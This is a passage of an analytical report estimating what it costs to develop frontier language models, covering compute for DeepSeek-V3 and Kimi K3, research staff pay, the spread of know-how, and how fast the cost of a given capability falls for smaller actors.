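Denain and Wu had an earlier Epoch AI estimate for OpenAI in 2024. They could add two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI), because both went public in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to disclose what they spent on compute for research and development. Denain and Wu then estimated how much of that spending went into the final training runs of the models each company released. They compared each year of spending with the models released in the 12 months starting one quarter later, because a company pays for the compute some months before the release.

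To turn a model's training compute into money, they divided the number of operations by the speed of the chips to get chip-hours, and multiplied by a rental price:

$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{FLOP}}{\text{peak FLOP per second} \times \text{utilisation} \times 3600} \times \text{price per chip-hour}$$

Denain and Wu assumed that chips achieve 15–35% of their rated speed (their "utilisation") during pretraining and cost $1.50 to $3 an hour. They ran the calculation 50,000 times with different values to see how much the result varied. For reinforcement learning they assumed much lower utilisation, because the model spends most of its time generating attempts. Their article gives this range as 5–20% in one place and 1–10% in another.

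| Company and period of spending | Compute for research and development | Share spent on final runs | Final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% | about $480 million |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $27 million |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $32 million |

All three companies spent most of the money on something other than final runs, but the exact share spent on final runs is less certain. MiniMax's share depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model whose final run might have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, but this is too low because the calculation still includes the experiments for Hailuo. Z.ai's disclosed spending covers only compute bought from other companies, so any experiments on its own machines would lower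 its share further.

These companies spent 4 to 10 times as much on all their research compute as on final runs. Cottier and colleagues had estimated development compute at only 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run. The estimates differ partly because Cottier and colleagues counted the work leading up to one model, whereas Denain and Wu counted everything a company's researchers did, including work that might help only with later models. Denain and Wu also measured dollars rather than operations, and each operation costs more in experiments because they keep chips less busy than a well-prepared final run does. But research may well have taken a growing share of budgets too, which would explain why budgets have risen so much faster than the price of the largest run.

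Anthropic is spending on compute at an annual rate of $40 billion. If it still divides that between training and inference as it planned to in 2025, about $24 billion goes to training. If a tenth of that goes to final runs, as at OpenAI in 2024, Anthropic spends roughly $2.4 billion a year on the final runs of all its models together. Both ratios may have changed, but this rough estimate is at least compatible with individual runs costing hundreds of millions of dollars.

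### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million covered

DeepSeek's figure was accurate, and the company explained it clearly. Its technical report on V3 lists 2.664 million chip-hours for pretraining, 119,000 for teaching the model to handle longer texts, and 5,000 for post-training. The total is 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 an hour, which gives $5.576 million.

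According to the same report, the $5.6 million excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design, methods and data. It also excludes salaries and the price of the 2,048-chip cluster. V3 learned some of its reasoning from an early model in DeepSeek's R1 series, whose development was a separate expense. Even so, when DeepSeek became famous in January 2025, many people compared the $5.6 million with the billions American companies were spending.

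Nobody outside DeepSeek knows the full cost of V3. If DeepSeek's final runs used the same share of its research compute as those of the three companies above, V3's $5.6 million final run would imply a total research compute cost of $25 million to $58 million. Buying the cluster would have cost about $82 million, at $40,000 a chip including servers and networking. V3 was cheap by any of these measures, but a start-up with $5.6 million could not have developed it from scratch.

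The disclosure lets outsiders check the usual assumptions. V3 has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Pretraining took about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, by the rule of six operations per parameter per token. Over the 2.664 million chip-hours, that is $3.4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second for each chip, or 35% of the rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic. DeepSeek did much of the work in 8-bit arithmetic, which is faster, so a company using only 16-bit arithmetic might not have reached 35%.

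### Pricing Kimi K3

Moonshot hasn't published such a figure for Kimi K3. *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, an explainer on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, puts the model's active parameters at 104.2 billion and says Moonshot hasn't disclosed the number of training tokens, the number and type of chips, or the chip-hours. NVIDIA's technical summary of the model also lists the amount of training text as undisclosed.

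A reasonable guess is 30 trillion tokens. Moonshot trained K2 on 15.5 trillion, according to the Kimi Team (2025), in *Kimi K2*, and then trained it on roughly 15 trillion more to make K2.5, according to the Kimi Team (2026), in *Kimi K2.5*. DeepSeek used 33 trillion for V4. With 30 trillion tokens, K3's pretraining comes to

$$C \approx 6 \times (104.2 \times 10^{9}) \times (30 \times 10^{12}) \approx 1.9 \times 10^{25} \text{ FLOP}$$

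An H100 chip is rated at $9.89 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP per second. At the 35% utilisation that DeepSeek achieved, the run takes about 15 million chip-hours, which cost $30 million at $2 an hour. The table shows how much this estimate depends on each assumption.

| Change from the basic estimate | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None (30 trillion tokens, 35% utilisation, $2 an hour) | 15 million | $30 million |
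| 15 trillion tokens | 7.5 million | $15 million |
| 45 trillion tokens | 23 million | $45 million |
| 25% utilisation | 21 million | $42 million |
| 15% utilisation | 35 million | $70 million |
| $1.50 an hour | 15 million | $23 million |
| $3 an hour | 15 million | $45 million |
| 15 trillion tokens and $1.50 an hour | 7.5 million | $11 million |
| 45 trillion tokens, 15% utilisation and $3 an hour | 53 million | $158 million |

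The basic estimate is probably a little low. It assumes 35% utilisation, which is at the top of the range that Denain and Wu use, and the middle of their ranges for utilisation and price would give nearly $50 million. But they chose that utilisation range for H800 chips, and chips with faster connections should achieve somewhat higher utilisation.

Reinforcement learning in Moonshot's sandboxes could add a lot to the cost. In *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, codepointer explains that Moonshot ran it with compute saved elsewhere in the design. If reinforcement learning took a tenth as many operations as pretraining, but at 5% utilisation instead of 35%, each operation would cost seven times as much, and the total would rise by 70%, from $30 million to $51 million.

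Reports about Moonshot's chips offer a partial check. On 31 July 2026, Bloomberg reported that Moonshot had an agreement to use about 20,000 Nvidia chips from Alibaba, one of its largest investors. According to Reuters' summary, this cluster provides a key portion of the computing power behind the Kimi models. The Next Web goes further and describes Moonshot as training K3 on it. The chips are from Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Several of Bloomberg's sources specified the H200, which has more memory than the H100 but the same rated speed for this arithmetic. Alibaba denied providing H200s but did not deny the agreement.

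On 20,000 such chips, training would have taken 31 days under the basic estimate and 73 days under the version with 15% utilisation. Both are plausible lengths for a pretraining run, but this is a weak check on the estimate, because a run three times as large would also have fitted into a few months.

Moonshot probably used other chips as well. Asianet Newsable's *China's Moonshot Reportedly Seeks Access To More NVDA Blackwell Chips* cites a report by The Information that K3's training involved Blackwell chips, the generation after Hopper, from at least two Chinese cloud companies. Blackwell chips are faster but more expensive to rent, so using them would change the number of chip-hours more than the cost.

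More recently, Bloomberg has seen documents that describe Moonshot renting 32 servers with Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip that the United States bars from sale to China. Moonshot disputes the documents (Stan 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*). Such servers normally hold eight chips each, so 32 of them would hold 256. Whether the documents are genuine makes very little difference to the cost of K3, though it matters a good deal for export controls.

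The cluster is much larger than the final run required. Over a year, 20,000 chips provide 175 million chip-hours, which would cost $350 million at $2 an hour. K3's pretraining would use about 9% of those chip-hours. If Moonshot had the cluster for most of the year before the release, the rest went to experiments, reinforcement learning, other models and perhaps serving users.

### What a follower can skip

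A follower has to pay for its own final run, including reinforcement learning, which costs tens of millions of dollars for a model like K3. It can rent a cluster instead of buying one if a provider is willing, but a new customer can't simply order 20,000 closely connected chips on demand. Moonshot had an investor with a cloud business, but according to Asianet Newsable it still couldn't get enough Blackwell chips from any single supplier.

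Followers may save money on experiments by copying methods that others have already tested. For example, 华尔街见闻 explains that K3 uses twice as many experts for each token as K2 did, which would normally double the data sent between chips to reach those experts. Moonshot avoided this by using LatentMoE, a method Nvidia had published in January, which halves the size of the data sent to each expert. Many of the other techniques for training such models were already familiar by the time of DeepSeek-V3. Moonshot didn't have to pay for the experiments that led to any of these methods.

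But followers have to run their own experiments when they combine borrowed methods or build a larger model, because they can't learn from papers exactly what will go wrong in their particular model. Moonshot's K3 has 93 layers, up from 61 in K2, and accepts texts about eight times as long. Moonshot had to redesign how the network stores what it has read, partly because the earlier version could produce numbers too large for the chips' arithmetic.

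Data from Denain and Wu give a rough idea of how much followers save. Suppose that three developers each spend $30 million on final runs and divide their research compute as OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax did. The first would spend about $310 million in total, the second $240 million and the third $130 million. If the differences came entirely from learning from others, followers would be saving between about a fifth and three-fifths of the total cost. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive because it covers only three companies and has wide error bars, and the gap between MiniMax and Z.ai mostly disappears when the video model is excluded. The data don't support the idea that a follower can skip the experiments and pay only for the final run.

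A follower on Moonshot's level therefore probably needs a few hundred million dollars a year for compute. That is a small fraction of what OpenAI spends. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, enough in principle to do all the arithmetic of K3's pretraining in nine hours. But a few hundred million dollars is far more than a university group or a criminal gang could afford. A poor state might raise $30 million for one run, but it would have only one attempt and no one who had done it before.

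## What skilled people cost, and how their know-how spreads

A state would find it expensive to hire people who had developed large AI models before. Cottier and colleagues estimated staff costs for OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra, and Meta's OPT-175B, an attempt to replicate GPT-3. Researchers, engineers and their managers accounted for between 29% and 49% (Gemini Ultra) of the development cost when equity (shares and options in the company) was included, and for roughly a fifth to a third without it. GPT-4's staff cost tens of millions of dollars, compared with $90 million for its hardware.

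Cottier and colleagues had no payroll data, so they counted the people credited on each model, guessed how much of their time it took, and assumed typical pay of $330,000 a year including equity. OpenAI credited 25 people for GPT-3 and 284 for GPT-4, while Google credited 941 for Gemini. They think Gemini's 49% staff share of cost is unusually high, partly because Google credited so many people and partly because its own chips cost it less than bought ones.

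### Paying people in shares

Pay seems to have risen a lot since then. The best evidence is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October to sell shares to the public. Anthropic recorded $2.2 billion of stock-based pay in the first half of 2026, compared with $1.2 billion in all of 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*. Spread over the 5,300 people it employed in September, that is about $830,000 a year each, on top of salary. The $2.2 billion leaves out restricted stock units, a kind of share award that Anthropic will count as an expense only once it goes public. If it had gone public on 30 June, it would have recorded another $2.9 billion, some of it probably for work in earlier years.

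Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the same six months. Stock-based pay was 27% of that pay and compute combined, or 46% if the whole $2.9 billion counts. These percentages omit salaries and include employees who do no research, so they aren't directly comparable with those of Cottier and colleagues. Still, people seem to account for a large part of the cost, even at a company whose compute spending is growing fast.

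Compute takes a larger share of spending elsewhere. Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at Nvidia, told R&D World that his team's compute costs far more than its employees do. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, OpenAI had costs of $34 billion in 2025 and paid close to half of that to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier. OpenAI's accounts for that year became public through the press, not a filing.

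Paying in shares saves cash, but it only works for a company that investors expect to become very valuable. It also makes people reluctant to leave. Anthropic's outstanding options were worth $98.2 billion on paper at the end of June, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*, but holders could not yet exercise about $48 billion worth. Employees who leave normally lose the options they can't yet exercise, so a rival has to compensate them for the loss, which would take about $9 million for an average employee and presumably far more for a well-known researcher who joined early.

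Figures for individual pay packages come from the press. Tech Buzz China's *DeepSeek’s Bet That Efficiency Can Compete With Scale* says that Guo Daya, a key contributor to DeepSeek's R1 model, moved to ByteDance for a reported 100 million yuan ($14 million) a year. A follower could afford one such person, but twenty would cost $280 million a year, about as much as a follower on Moonshot's level might spend on compute.

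### Three hundred people or five thousand

Anthropic disclosed its head count in the filing. Most of the other numbers are outside estimates.

| Developer | Head count | Date | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | about 940 | end of 2024 | disclosed |
| Anthropic | 5,300 | September 2026 | disclosed |
| OpenAI | over 5,000 | June 2026 | press estimate |
| ByteDance, Doubao only | 2,000 | June 2026 | press estimate |
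| Moonshot | roughly 300 | August 2026 | press report |
| DeepSeek | under 200 | 2025 | press estimate |

The estimates for OpenAI and ByteDance come from 聯合新聞網's *DeepSeek 大徵才 人力將倍增 補齊邁向商業化各項能力*. The same article gives Anthropic only 3,000 employees, so either Anthropic hired very fast over the summer or such estimates can be badly out of date.

According to 張's *AI企業鬥搶人才！ DeepSeek擬倍增人手 早前獲騰訊及國家隊入股*, DeepSeek doesn't disclose its head count, but Bloomberg estimates it at under 200. LabIndex's *DeepSeek Before V4* puts it at about 200, with over 100 in research. Tech Buzz China, however, counted 391 authors on DeepSeek's papers and found that only 25 had left, which leaves 366. Some of these may have been interns or outside collaborators, or the head count estimates may be too low. Either way, DeepSeek is much smaller than Anthropic.

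The gap in research staff is probably smaller than the gap in total staff, since the largest developers also employ people to sell and support their products. Fortune (2026) reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told his staff that the company does very few things and that people generally don't work overtime. But in June DeepSeek announced that it would at least double every department, according to *China's DeepSeek to at Least Double Workforce in Race to AGI* (Liu, 2026).

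If each person cost $330,000 a year, as Cottier and colleagues assumed, a team of 300 would cost about $100 million a year. That is a lot for a poor state, but less than the cost of the compute the team would need. Finding 300 suitable people who are willing to come may be harder than paying them.

### What experience adds

Like bomb design, training a model on thousands of chips takes tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practice and cannot fully write down. It is needed, for example, to balance the work among the subnetworks, called experts, in Kimi K3. For each token, K3's router picks the experts with the highest scores. Without correction, a few experts get most of the tokens and learn the most from them, so they get even more, while others stop learning. The experts also sit on different chips, so the whole run slows to the pace of the busiest chip.

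DeepSeek had already published a remedy, which codepointer explains. The router adds a bias $b_j$ to the score of each expert $j$. After every training step, the bias falls by a fixed amount if the expert received too many tokens and rises by the same amount if it received too few. With nearly a thousand experts this works badly, because the biases either overshoot or take too long to settle. Moonshot calculates them directly instead. For each token $i$, it takes the expert's score $s_{ij}$ and subtracts $\alpha_i$, the cutoff for being among the chosen experts. If every expert should receive $q$ tokens, the new bias is

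$$b_j = -\left[\text{the } (q+1)\text{th largest value of } (s_{ij} - \alpha_i)\right]$$

Suppose an expert should receive two of five tokens, and its margins over the cutoff on them are 0.4, 0.1, −0.2, −0.3 and −0.6. The third-largest margin is −0.2, so the bias is 0.2. Adding 0.2 to each margin leaves exactly two above zero.

The formula is easy to use once found, but it is harder to recognise that the fixed adjustment is causing the trouble, because so much else can go wrong in a training run. Moonshot calls a related skill "taste", a sense of which technical directions are promising and which benchmark improvements matter, according to The Blaze's *China's hottest start-up thinks it can beat the West* (2026). When MoBA, its project on handling long texts, stalled repeatedly, Moonshot temporarily brought in experts from across the company, who rewrote the underlying logic. A start-up with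 ten engineers would not have other teams of experts to draw on.

### How the know-how gets out

Moonshot published its remedy and the rest of K3's design in a 47-page technical report. It also released working code that others can start from if they want to build something similar. The code runs K3's new attention layers efficiently, moves data between experts on different chips, and manages the sandboxes used in reinforcement learning.

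Moonshot had itself benefited from such openness. K3 compresses its working memory with a method from DeepSeek-V2, and codepointer calculates that this makes the memory in the layers that use it about 42 times smaller than in a standard design. Some of this information comes out before a model is released. Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, gave a technical talk at an Nvidia conference in March 2026, four months before K3's release, and DIGITIMES's *Kimi K3 surge traces to Moonshot AI's GTC roadmap* (2026) traces K3 to the work on model design and training that he described.

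These publications come mostly from followers, though, so they explain how to build a follower's model. The leaders' unpublished methods have to spread in other ways, such as through researchers changing employers. Besides Guo, DeepSeek has lost Wang Bingxuan, a core author of its first model, to Tencent, and Luo Fuli, who now leads Xiaomi's model team. Liang has tried to slow these departures by asking investors not to poach his staff or fund companies they start. All three researchers went to large companies that could offer high pay and plenty of chips. A criminal group is unlikely to hire Moonshot's engineers, even though it can read Moonshot's report.

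People also carry methods between countries. Yang worked at Google and Meta before he co-founded Moonshot, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026). A Hoover Institution study (2026) traced the careers of the 356 researchers who wrote DeepSeek's seven main papers. Eighty had an American affiliation at some point, and most of them are now in China. These 80 were also the most accomplished group, with an average of 4,108 citations each.

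But 145 of the 271 authors with known affiliations had spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions, including 10 of the 31 people who worked on all seven papers, so experience at an American company is not essential. These researchers did have strong universities and experienced colleagues, though. About 80% of Moonshot's employees graduated from China's elite universities, according to The Blaze, and few poor states could recruit from a similar pool.

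### Can AI replace the missing staff?

AI systems that write code and run experiments might let a follower manage with fewer people. Anthropic says in its share prospectus that its Claude models wrote 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026, and that its average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Anthropic can get into legal trouble for false statements in a prospectus, but it chose which figures to present, and more code doesn't necessarily mean more progress.

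Even a 45-fold gain in coding would not make a team 45 times smaller. If a fraction $f$ of the work becomes $s$ times faster and the rest stays the same, a team of $N_0$ people shrinks to

$$N = N_0\left(1 - f + \frac{f}{s}\right)$$

Suppose a project needs 100 people and coding makes up 60% of their work. With $s = 45$, it would still need 41 people, nearly all for choosing experiments, interpreting results and working out why a run has failed. These tasks require the most experience. AI may help with them too, but its advice is hard to check when the only real test is a run that costs millions of dollars. AI can help more with adapting published software to different chips, because a quick test shows whether the program works.

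Hiring suggests that AI has not replaced many people so far. Anthropic had more than five times as many employees in September as at the end of 2024, despite having some of the best coding models in the world. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly ramps up hiring as it maps out new growth plans* (2026) reports that the head of the DeepSeek team that builds coding agents advertised about 150 openings in the same month. Both companies are trying to do much more than before, so their hiring doesn't show how many people they would need to repeat last year's work. AI has probably reduced that number, which is the one that matters for a follower, but the leaders get the same help, usually earlier.

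### If talent were the binding limit

Liang told investors in May that keeping his team together mattered more than money or resources, and that losing it was DeepSeek's biggest risk. He was about to raise more than $7 billion, so it makes sense that he worried most about something money couldn't guarantee. He also wanted those investors to leave his staff alone.

If he is right that talent matters most, developers with many chips but inexperienced or disorganised teams should do badly, and losing a few central people should set a developer back. Meta's trouble with Muse Spark after rebuilding its research team fits the first prediction. DeepSeek is evidence against the second, because it still produced V4 after losing Guo and Wang. But most of its core team had stayed, and nobody knows how good V4 would have been if Guo and Wang had stayed too.

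If followers mainly lacked know-how, they would probably also spend new money mainly on people and have chips they didn't know how to use well. But when Moonshot raised $500 million before building K3, Yang told staff that the money would go toward computing capacity and developing the model, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI closes $500 million Series C to fund Kimi-K3 development*. Moonshot was still looking for more chips after K3's release. DeepSeek is hiring heavily, but some of the jobs it advertised in June were for building data centres.

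For Moonshot and DeepSeek, compute is probably the tighter limit, partly because of export controls. High pay is compatible with this, since a researcher who can make scarce chips 10% more productive is worth a lot to a company with a large cluster. A poor state with $30 million and a rented cluster is in a different position. It could test whether experience or compute is its main limit by giving a capable but inexperienced team Moonshot's published code and enough compute to repeat K2. If the team came close to K2's performance, experience would matter less than most people in the field assume. If the team used up the money on failed runs, more chips would not have helped.

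## How fast the cost of a given capability falls

A state with $30 million could also wait for better chips and training methods to bring the cost down. Chips improve by roughly a third a year. Methods improve faster, but estimates of the rate range from about threefold to about sixtyfold a year. Someone who needs the cost to fall a hundredfold would wait four years at the low estimate and one year at the high estimate.

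### Better chips

Hardware price-performance is the amount of computation that a dollar buys. Researchers measure it by dividing each chip's rated speed by its price, then compare older chips with newer ones. *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (Scharre, 2024), a report for the think tank CNAS, relies on a study of AI chips released up to 2023, in which price-performance doubled every 2.1 years, or grew 39% a year. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) cites growth of about 30% a year. Cottier and colleagues assume that a chip keeps 72% of its value after a year, which is consistent with the 39% figure.

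At 39% a year, better chips alone would take 14 years to make a model a hundred times cheaper to train.

### Better methods

Algorithmic efficiency, or how little training compute a method needs to reach a given capability, is harder to measure. Researchers have to infer it from released models, and for each model they need a release date, an estimate of its training compute and a measure of its capability. Good data is scarce because many developers keep their compute secret and most benchmarks become too easy within a year or two.

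For some time the standard figure was 3 times a year, from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and others that covered pretraining between 2012 and 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares it with two similar figures, Dario Amodei's guess of about 4 times and an estimate of 3 times that other researchers derived from the price of using models. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because one figure is a guess and the other measures something different. The 2024 study also predates reasoning models.

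Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first solved the problem of benchmarks that become too easy. They put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale by assuming that a model's score depends on the gap between its capability $C$ and the benchmark's difficulty $D$:

$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha\,(C - D)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100%, and $\alpha$ describes how widely the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. We can compare two models even if nobody tested them on the same benchmark, as long as other models link the two benchmarks. GPT-4's estimated capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65.

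Ho and colleagues then related capability to training compute $F$:

$$C = k \ln F + b$$

The slope $k$ measures how much extra compute helps, and $b$ measures how good the method is. If $b$ rises by $\Delta b$ in a year, the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of $e^{\Delta b / k}$. The estimate of $k$ comes from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, chosen because Meta trained the models in each family the same way but at different sizes. With an average $k$ of 0.168 and a $\Delta b$ of 0.297, the compute needed falls by a factor of about 6 a year.

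This result depends heavily on $k$, which was estimated from only twelve models. Estimating $k$ from LLaMA 2 alone gives 4 times a year, and from LLaMA 3.1 alone gives 20, because a smaller $k$ means that compute accounts for less of the progress and methods account for more. The full range is 1 to 50 times a year.

Scher (2025) used a simpler method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, an analysis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). For each of several score levels on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, he identified the models that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model had. He then drew a line through them, whose slope shows how fast the required compute fell. The median fall across levels was 16× per year. The average, weighted by how much Scher trusted each level, was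 57× per year, which he rounds to 60×.

The estimates for individual capability levels range from 2 to 30,000 times a year. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to reach the level with the highest estimate, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less compute. Scher points out that training did not become ten times more efficient in that week.

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, objected that the result was mostly due to Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, which used a lot of compute for their ability. Scher repeated the calculation without them. The median stayed at 16 and the weighted average fell to 44, so Shah withdrew the objection. He still thinks the figures are too high, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to do well on benchmarks and test questions leak into training data. But he agrees that a factor of 3 a year is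 too low for followers.

Scher and Shah ended up with similar forecasts of how much less compute a developer would need in September 2026 to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a model released a year earlier. Scher's central guess was 20 times less, and Shah's was about 13 times less. Artificial Analysis has since revised its index, which makes the forecasts hard to score.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews most of these studies and gives a best guess of a tenfold fall each year, including post-training. Its author, who worked on some of the studies, calls the evidence shoddy.

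| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 study | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 | Pretraining, 2012 to 2023 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 times | 1 to 50 | Statistical model without distilled models |
| Epoch AI | 10 times | 2 to 50 | Judgement after reviewing the studies |
| Scher, median level | 16 times | | Lines through the most efficient models |
| Scher, overall view | 20 times | 2 to 200 | Judgement |
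| Scher, weighted average | 57 times | | Lines through the most efficient models |

### Why catching up is faster than advancing

Part of the disagreement comes from asking different questions. Scher measures how quickly the compute needed to repeat a capability falls once a developer has reached it. The main estimate by Ho and colleagues is closer to measuring the contribution of better methods to progress at the frontier. When they drew lines through models as Scher did, they got a median of about 10-fold a year instead of 6-fold, though they trusted this result less.

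Catching up can be faster than leading because followers know the goal is achievable, and often know roughly how the leader achieved it. They can also use the leader's model to write training data. The leader may have used far more compute than necessary, since a company racing to be first has little reason to minimize it. In that case, followers seem to make rapid progress just by avoiding the waste.

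An effect in the opposite direction is also possible. If returns to extra compute diminish quickly at the frontier, a better method could replace an enormous amount of compute. Scher thinks it is unclear how strong this effect is for practical tasks.

For a small actor, the relevant rate is catch-up, or how fast the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls. A single comparison by Scher suggests that this rate can be very high. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months after the company's Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed it with roughly a tenth of the training compute. That is equivalent to a 40-fold reduction per year, although Scher chose two models that were both unusually efficient when they came out.

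### Better data and bigger runs

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If methods had become 10 times more efficient each year, they would have become about a million times more efficient over that period. Epoch AI finds it hard to believe that changes in network design account for a gain that large, since the two models are built in broadly similar ways.

Better data probably explains much of the fall in cost. Developers used to train on largely unfiltered web pages. Now they filter heavily and have models write text aimed at particular skills. A small actor can copy a network design from a paper but may not be able to get the data used with it. Moonshot, for example, published K3's design without its training data. Good data is also expensive. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on it, and estimates based on training compute leave this cost out.

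Distillation also inflates the estimates, because they leave out the compute used to train the teacher model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 3% of the teacher's training compute, which looks like an efficiency gain of more than thirtyfold. Ho and colleagues tried to exclude distilled models for this reason, although developers often don't disclose which models they distilled. Scher includes them because followers will normally have stronger models to learn from. That makes sense for a start-up that can use the leaders' models, but a state cut off from those models should expect slower efficiency gains.

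Some gains also appear only in large training runs. Researchers at MIT FutureTech compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older network design that processes text one word at a time. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at $10^{15}$ FLOP and 26 times as efficient with thirty times more compute. According to *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, such scale-dependent improvements make up most of the past decade's efficiency gains in pretraining. The other improvements the team tested together raise efficiency less than tenfold.

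The team extrapolated a total gain of more than 20,000 times at $10^{23}$ FLOP, which is bold because its experiments stopped at $10^{18}$ FLOP. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* puts the gain from the transformer at only 10 to 50 times at large scale.

If the MIT team is broadly right, a university that trains small models gains less from new methods than the published rates suggest, and measured progress would slow if the leading developers stopped building larger models. But models improved a lot in 2025 without much growth in training compute, and Epoch AI attributes the improvement mainly to better data.

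### A capability that costs $500 million

Suppose the final training run for some capability costs $500 million today and a small actor can afford $5 million. The cost has to fall a hundredfold before the small actor can pay for that run. The table applies the earlier formula for a follower with a fixed budget, with $R = 100$, first with better methods alone and then with chips that also improve by 30% a year.

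| Yearly gain from methods | Wait, methods alone | Wait, with better chips | Cost after two years, methods alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 3.4 years | $56 million |
| 6 times | 2.6 years | 2.2 years | $14 million |
| 10 times | 2.0 years | 1.8 years | $5 million |
| 16 times | 1.7 years | 1.5 years | $2 million |
| 60 times | 1.1 years | 1.1 years | $140,000 |

Chips make a noticeable difference only at the lower rates. The highest rate, 60 times a year, is hard to believe for more than a year or two, since it would cut the cost of the $500 million run to about $2,300 after three years. Scher's own forecast of 20 times a year covers only the year ahead.

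The $5 million also covers only the final run. The companies that Denain and Wu studied spent 4 to 10 times as much on research compute as on final runs, which would bring the bill to between $20 million and $50 million. Staff costs don't fall when training becomes more efficient. A team of 300 would still cost about $100 million a year, so each further drop in the cost of the run would reduce the total by less. Small actors therefore benefit most if they can copy a working recipe and need few people to carry it out.

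### The price of using a model

The price of using a model, usually charged per token, is a separate quantity that is also falling. Scher finds that the price per token for a given score on the Artificial Analysis index fell by a factor of 37 a year at the median level and by a factor of 82 in his weighted average. OpenAI has called a factor of 40 a year a reasonable estimate.

The price of getting a task done has fallen more slowly, because newer models often write many more tokens before they answer:

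$$\text{price per task} = \text{price per token} \times \text{tokens per task}$$

If the price per token falls twentyfold but the new model uses four times as many tokens, the task becomes only five times cheaper. Scher reports that Gundlach and colleagues, in *The Price of Progress* (2025), accounted for the number of tokens used and found that the price of a given benchmark performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. To isolate the effect of better methods from those of cheaper hardware and competition between sellers, they then looked only at open models and divided out the fall in hardware prices, which left a fall of about threefold a year.

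A model that takes less compute to train can still cost more to use. Qwen3-30B-A3B took a tenth of the training compute of Qwen2.5-72B, but it costs more to use because it costs about the same per token and writes much longer answers. Comparisons based on training compute alone therefore make reasoning models look more efficient than they are, because these models make up for some of their smaller training runs by using more compute on each question.

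Scher thinks the cost per task matters little for dangerous uses. He cites a study in which AI agents developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each, which almost any criminal could afford. Shah replies that today's models are far from catastrophically dangerous, so it is better to look at economically useful tasks, where the cost per task does matter.

### The thousandfold projection

In 2024, Scharre projected that the cost of training a model of any given capability would fall by a factor of about 1,000 within five years. He assumed that price-performance doubles every 2.1 years and algorithmic efficiency every 8.4 months. Over five years, that gives

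$$2^{5/2.1} \times 2^{60/8.4} \approx 5.2 \times 141 \approx 740$$

A thousandfold fall would take slightly more than five years. On the same assumptions, training a model equal to GPT-4 would cost $4 million in 2024 and $250,000 in 2026, down from the $50 million Scharre estimated for GPT-4's final training run in 2022.

The last figure seems to have been reached early, at least on benchmarks. GPT-4 scored 21.5 on the version of the index that Scher used. EXAONE 4.0, with only 1.2 billion parameters, scored at least 25 in July 2025. At $2 per chip-hour and 35% utilisation of an H100, $250,000 would pay for pretraining a model of that size on about 22 trillion tokens, far more tokens than DeepSeek used for V3. EXAONE's training run probably cost less. But Shah couldn't explain how such a small model did so well, and it almost certainly stores fewer facts than GPT-4, so a user who needs broad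 knowledge might not consider the two equal.

Scharre was less accurate about the frontier. He projected that the most expensive final training run would cost $1.5 billion in 2026, almost four times the public estimate of about $400 million. The cost of the largest runs has risen more slowly than he expected, while the cost of older capabilities has fallen at least as fast as he expected.

### The AI scientist

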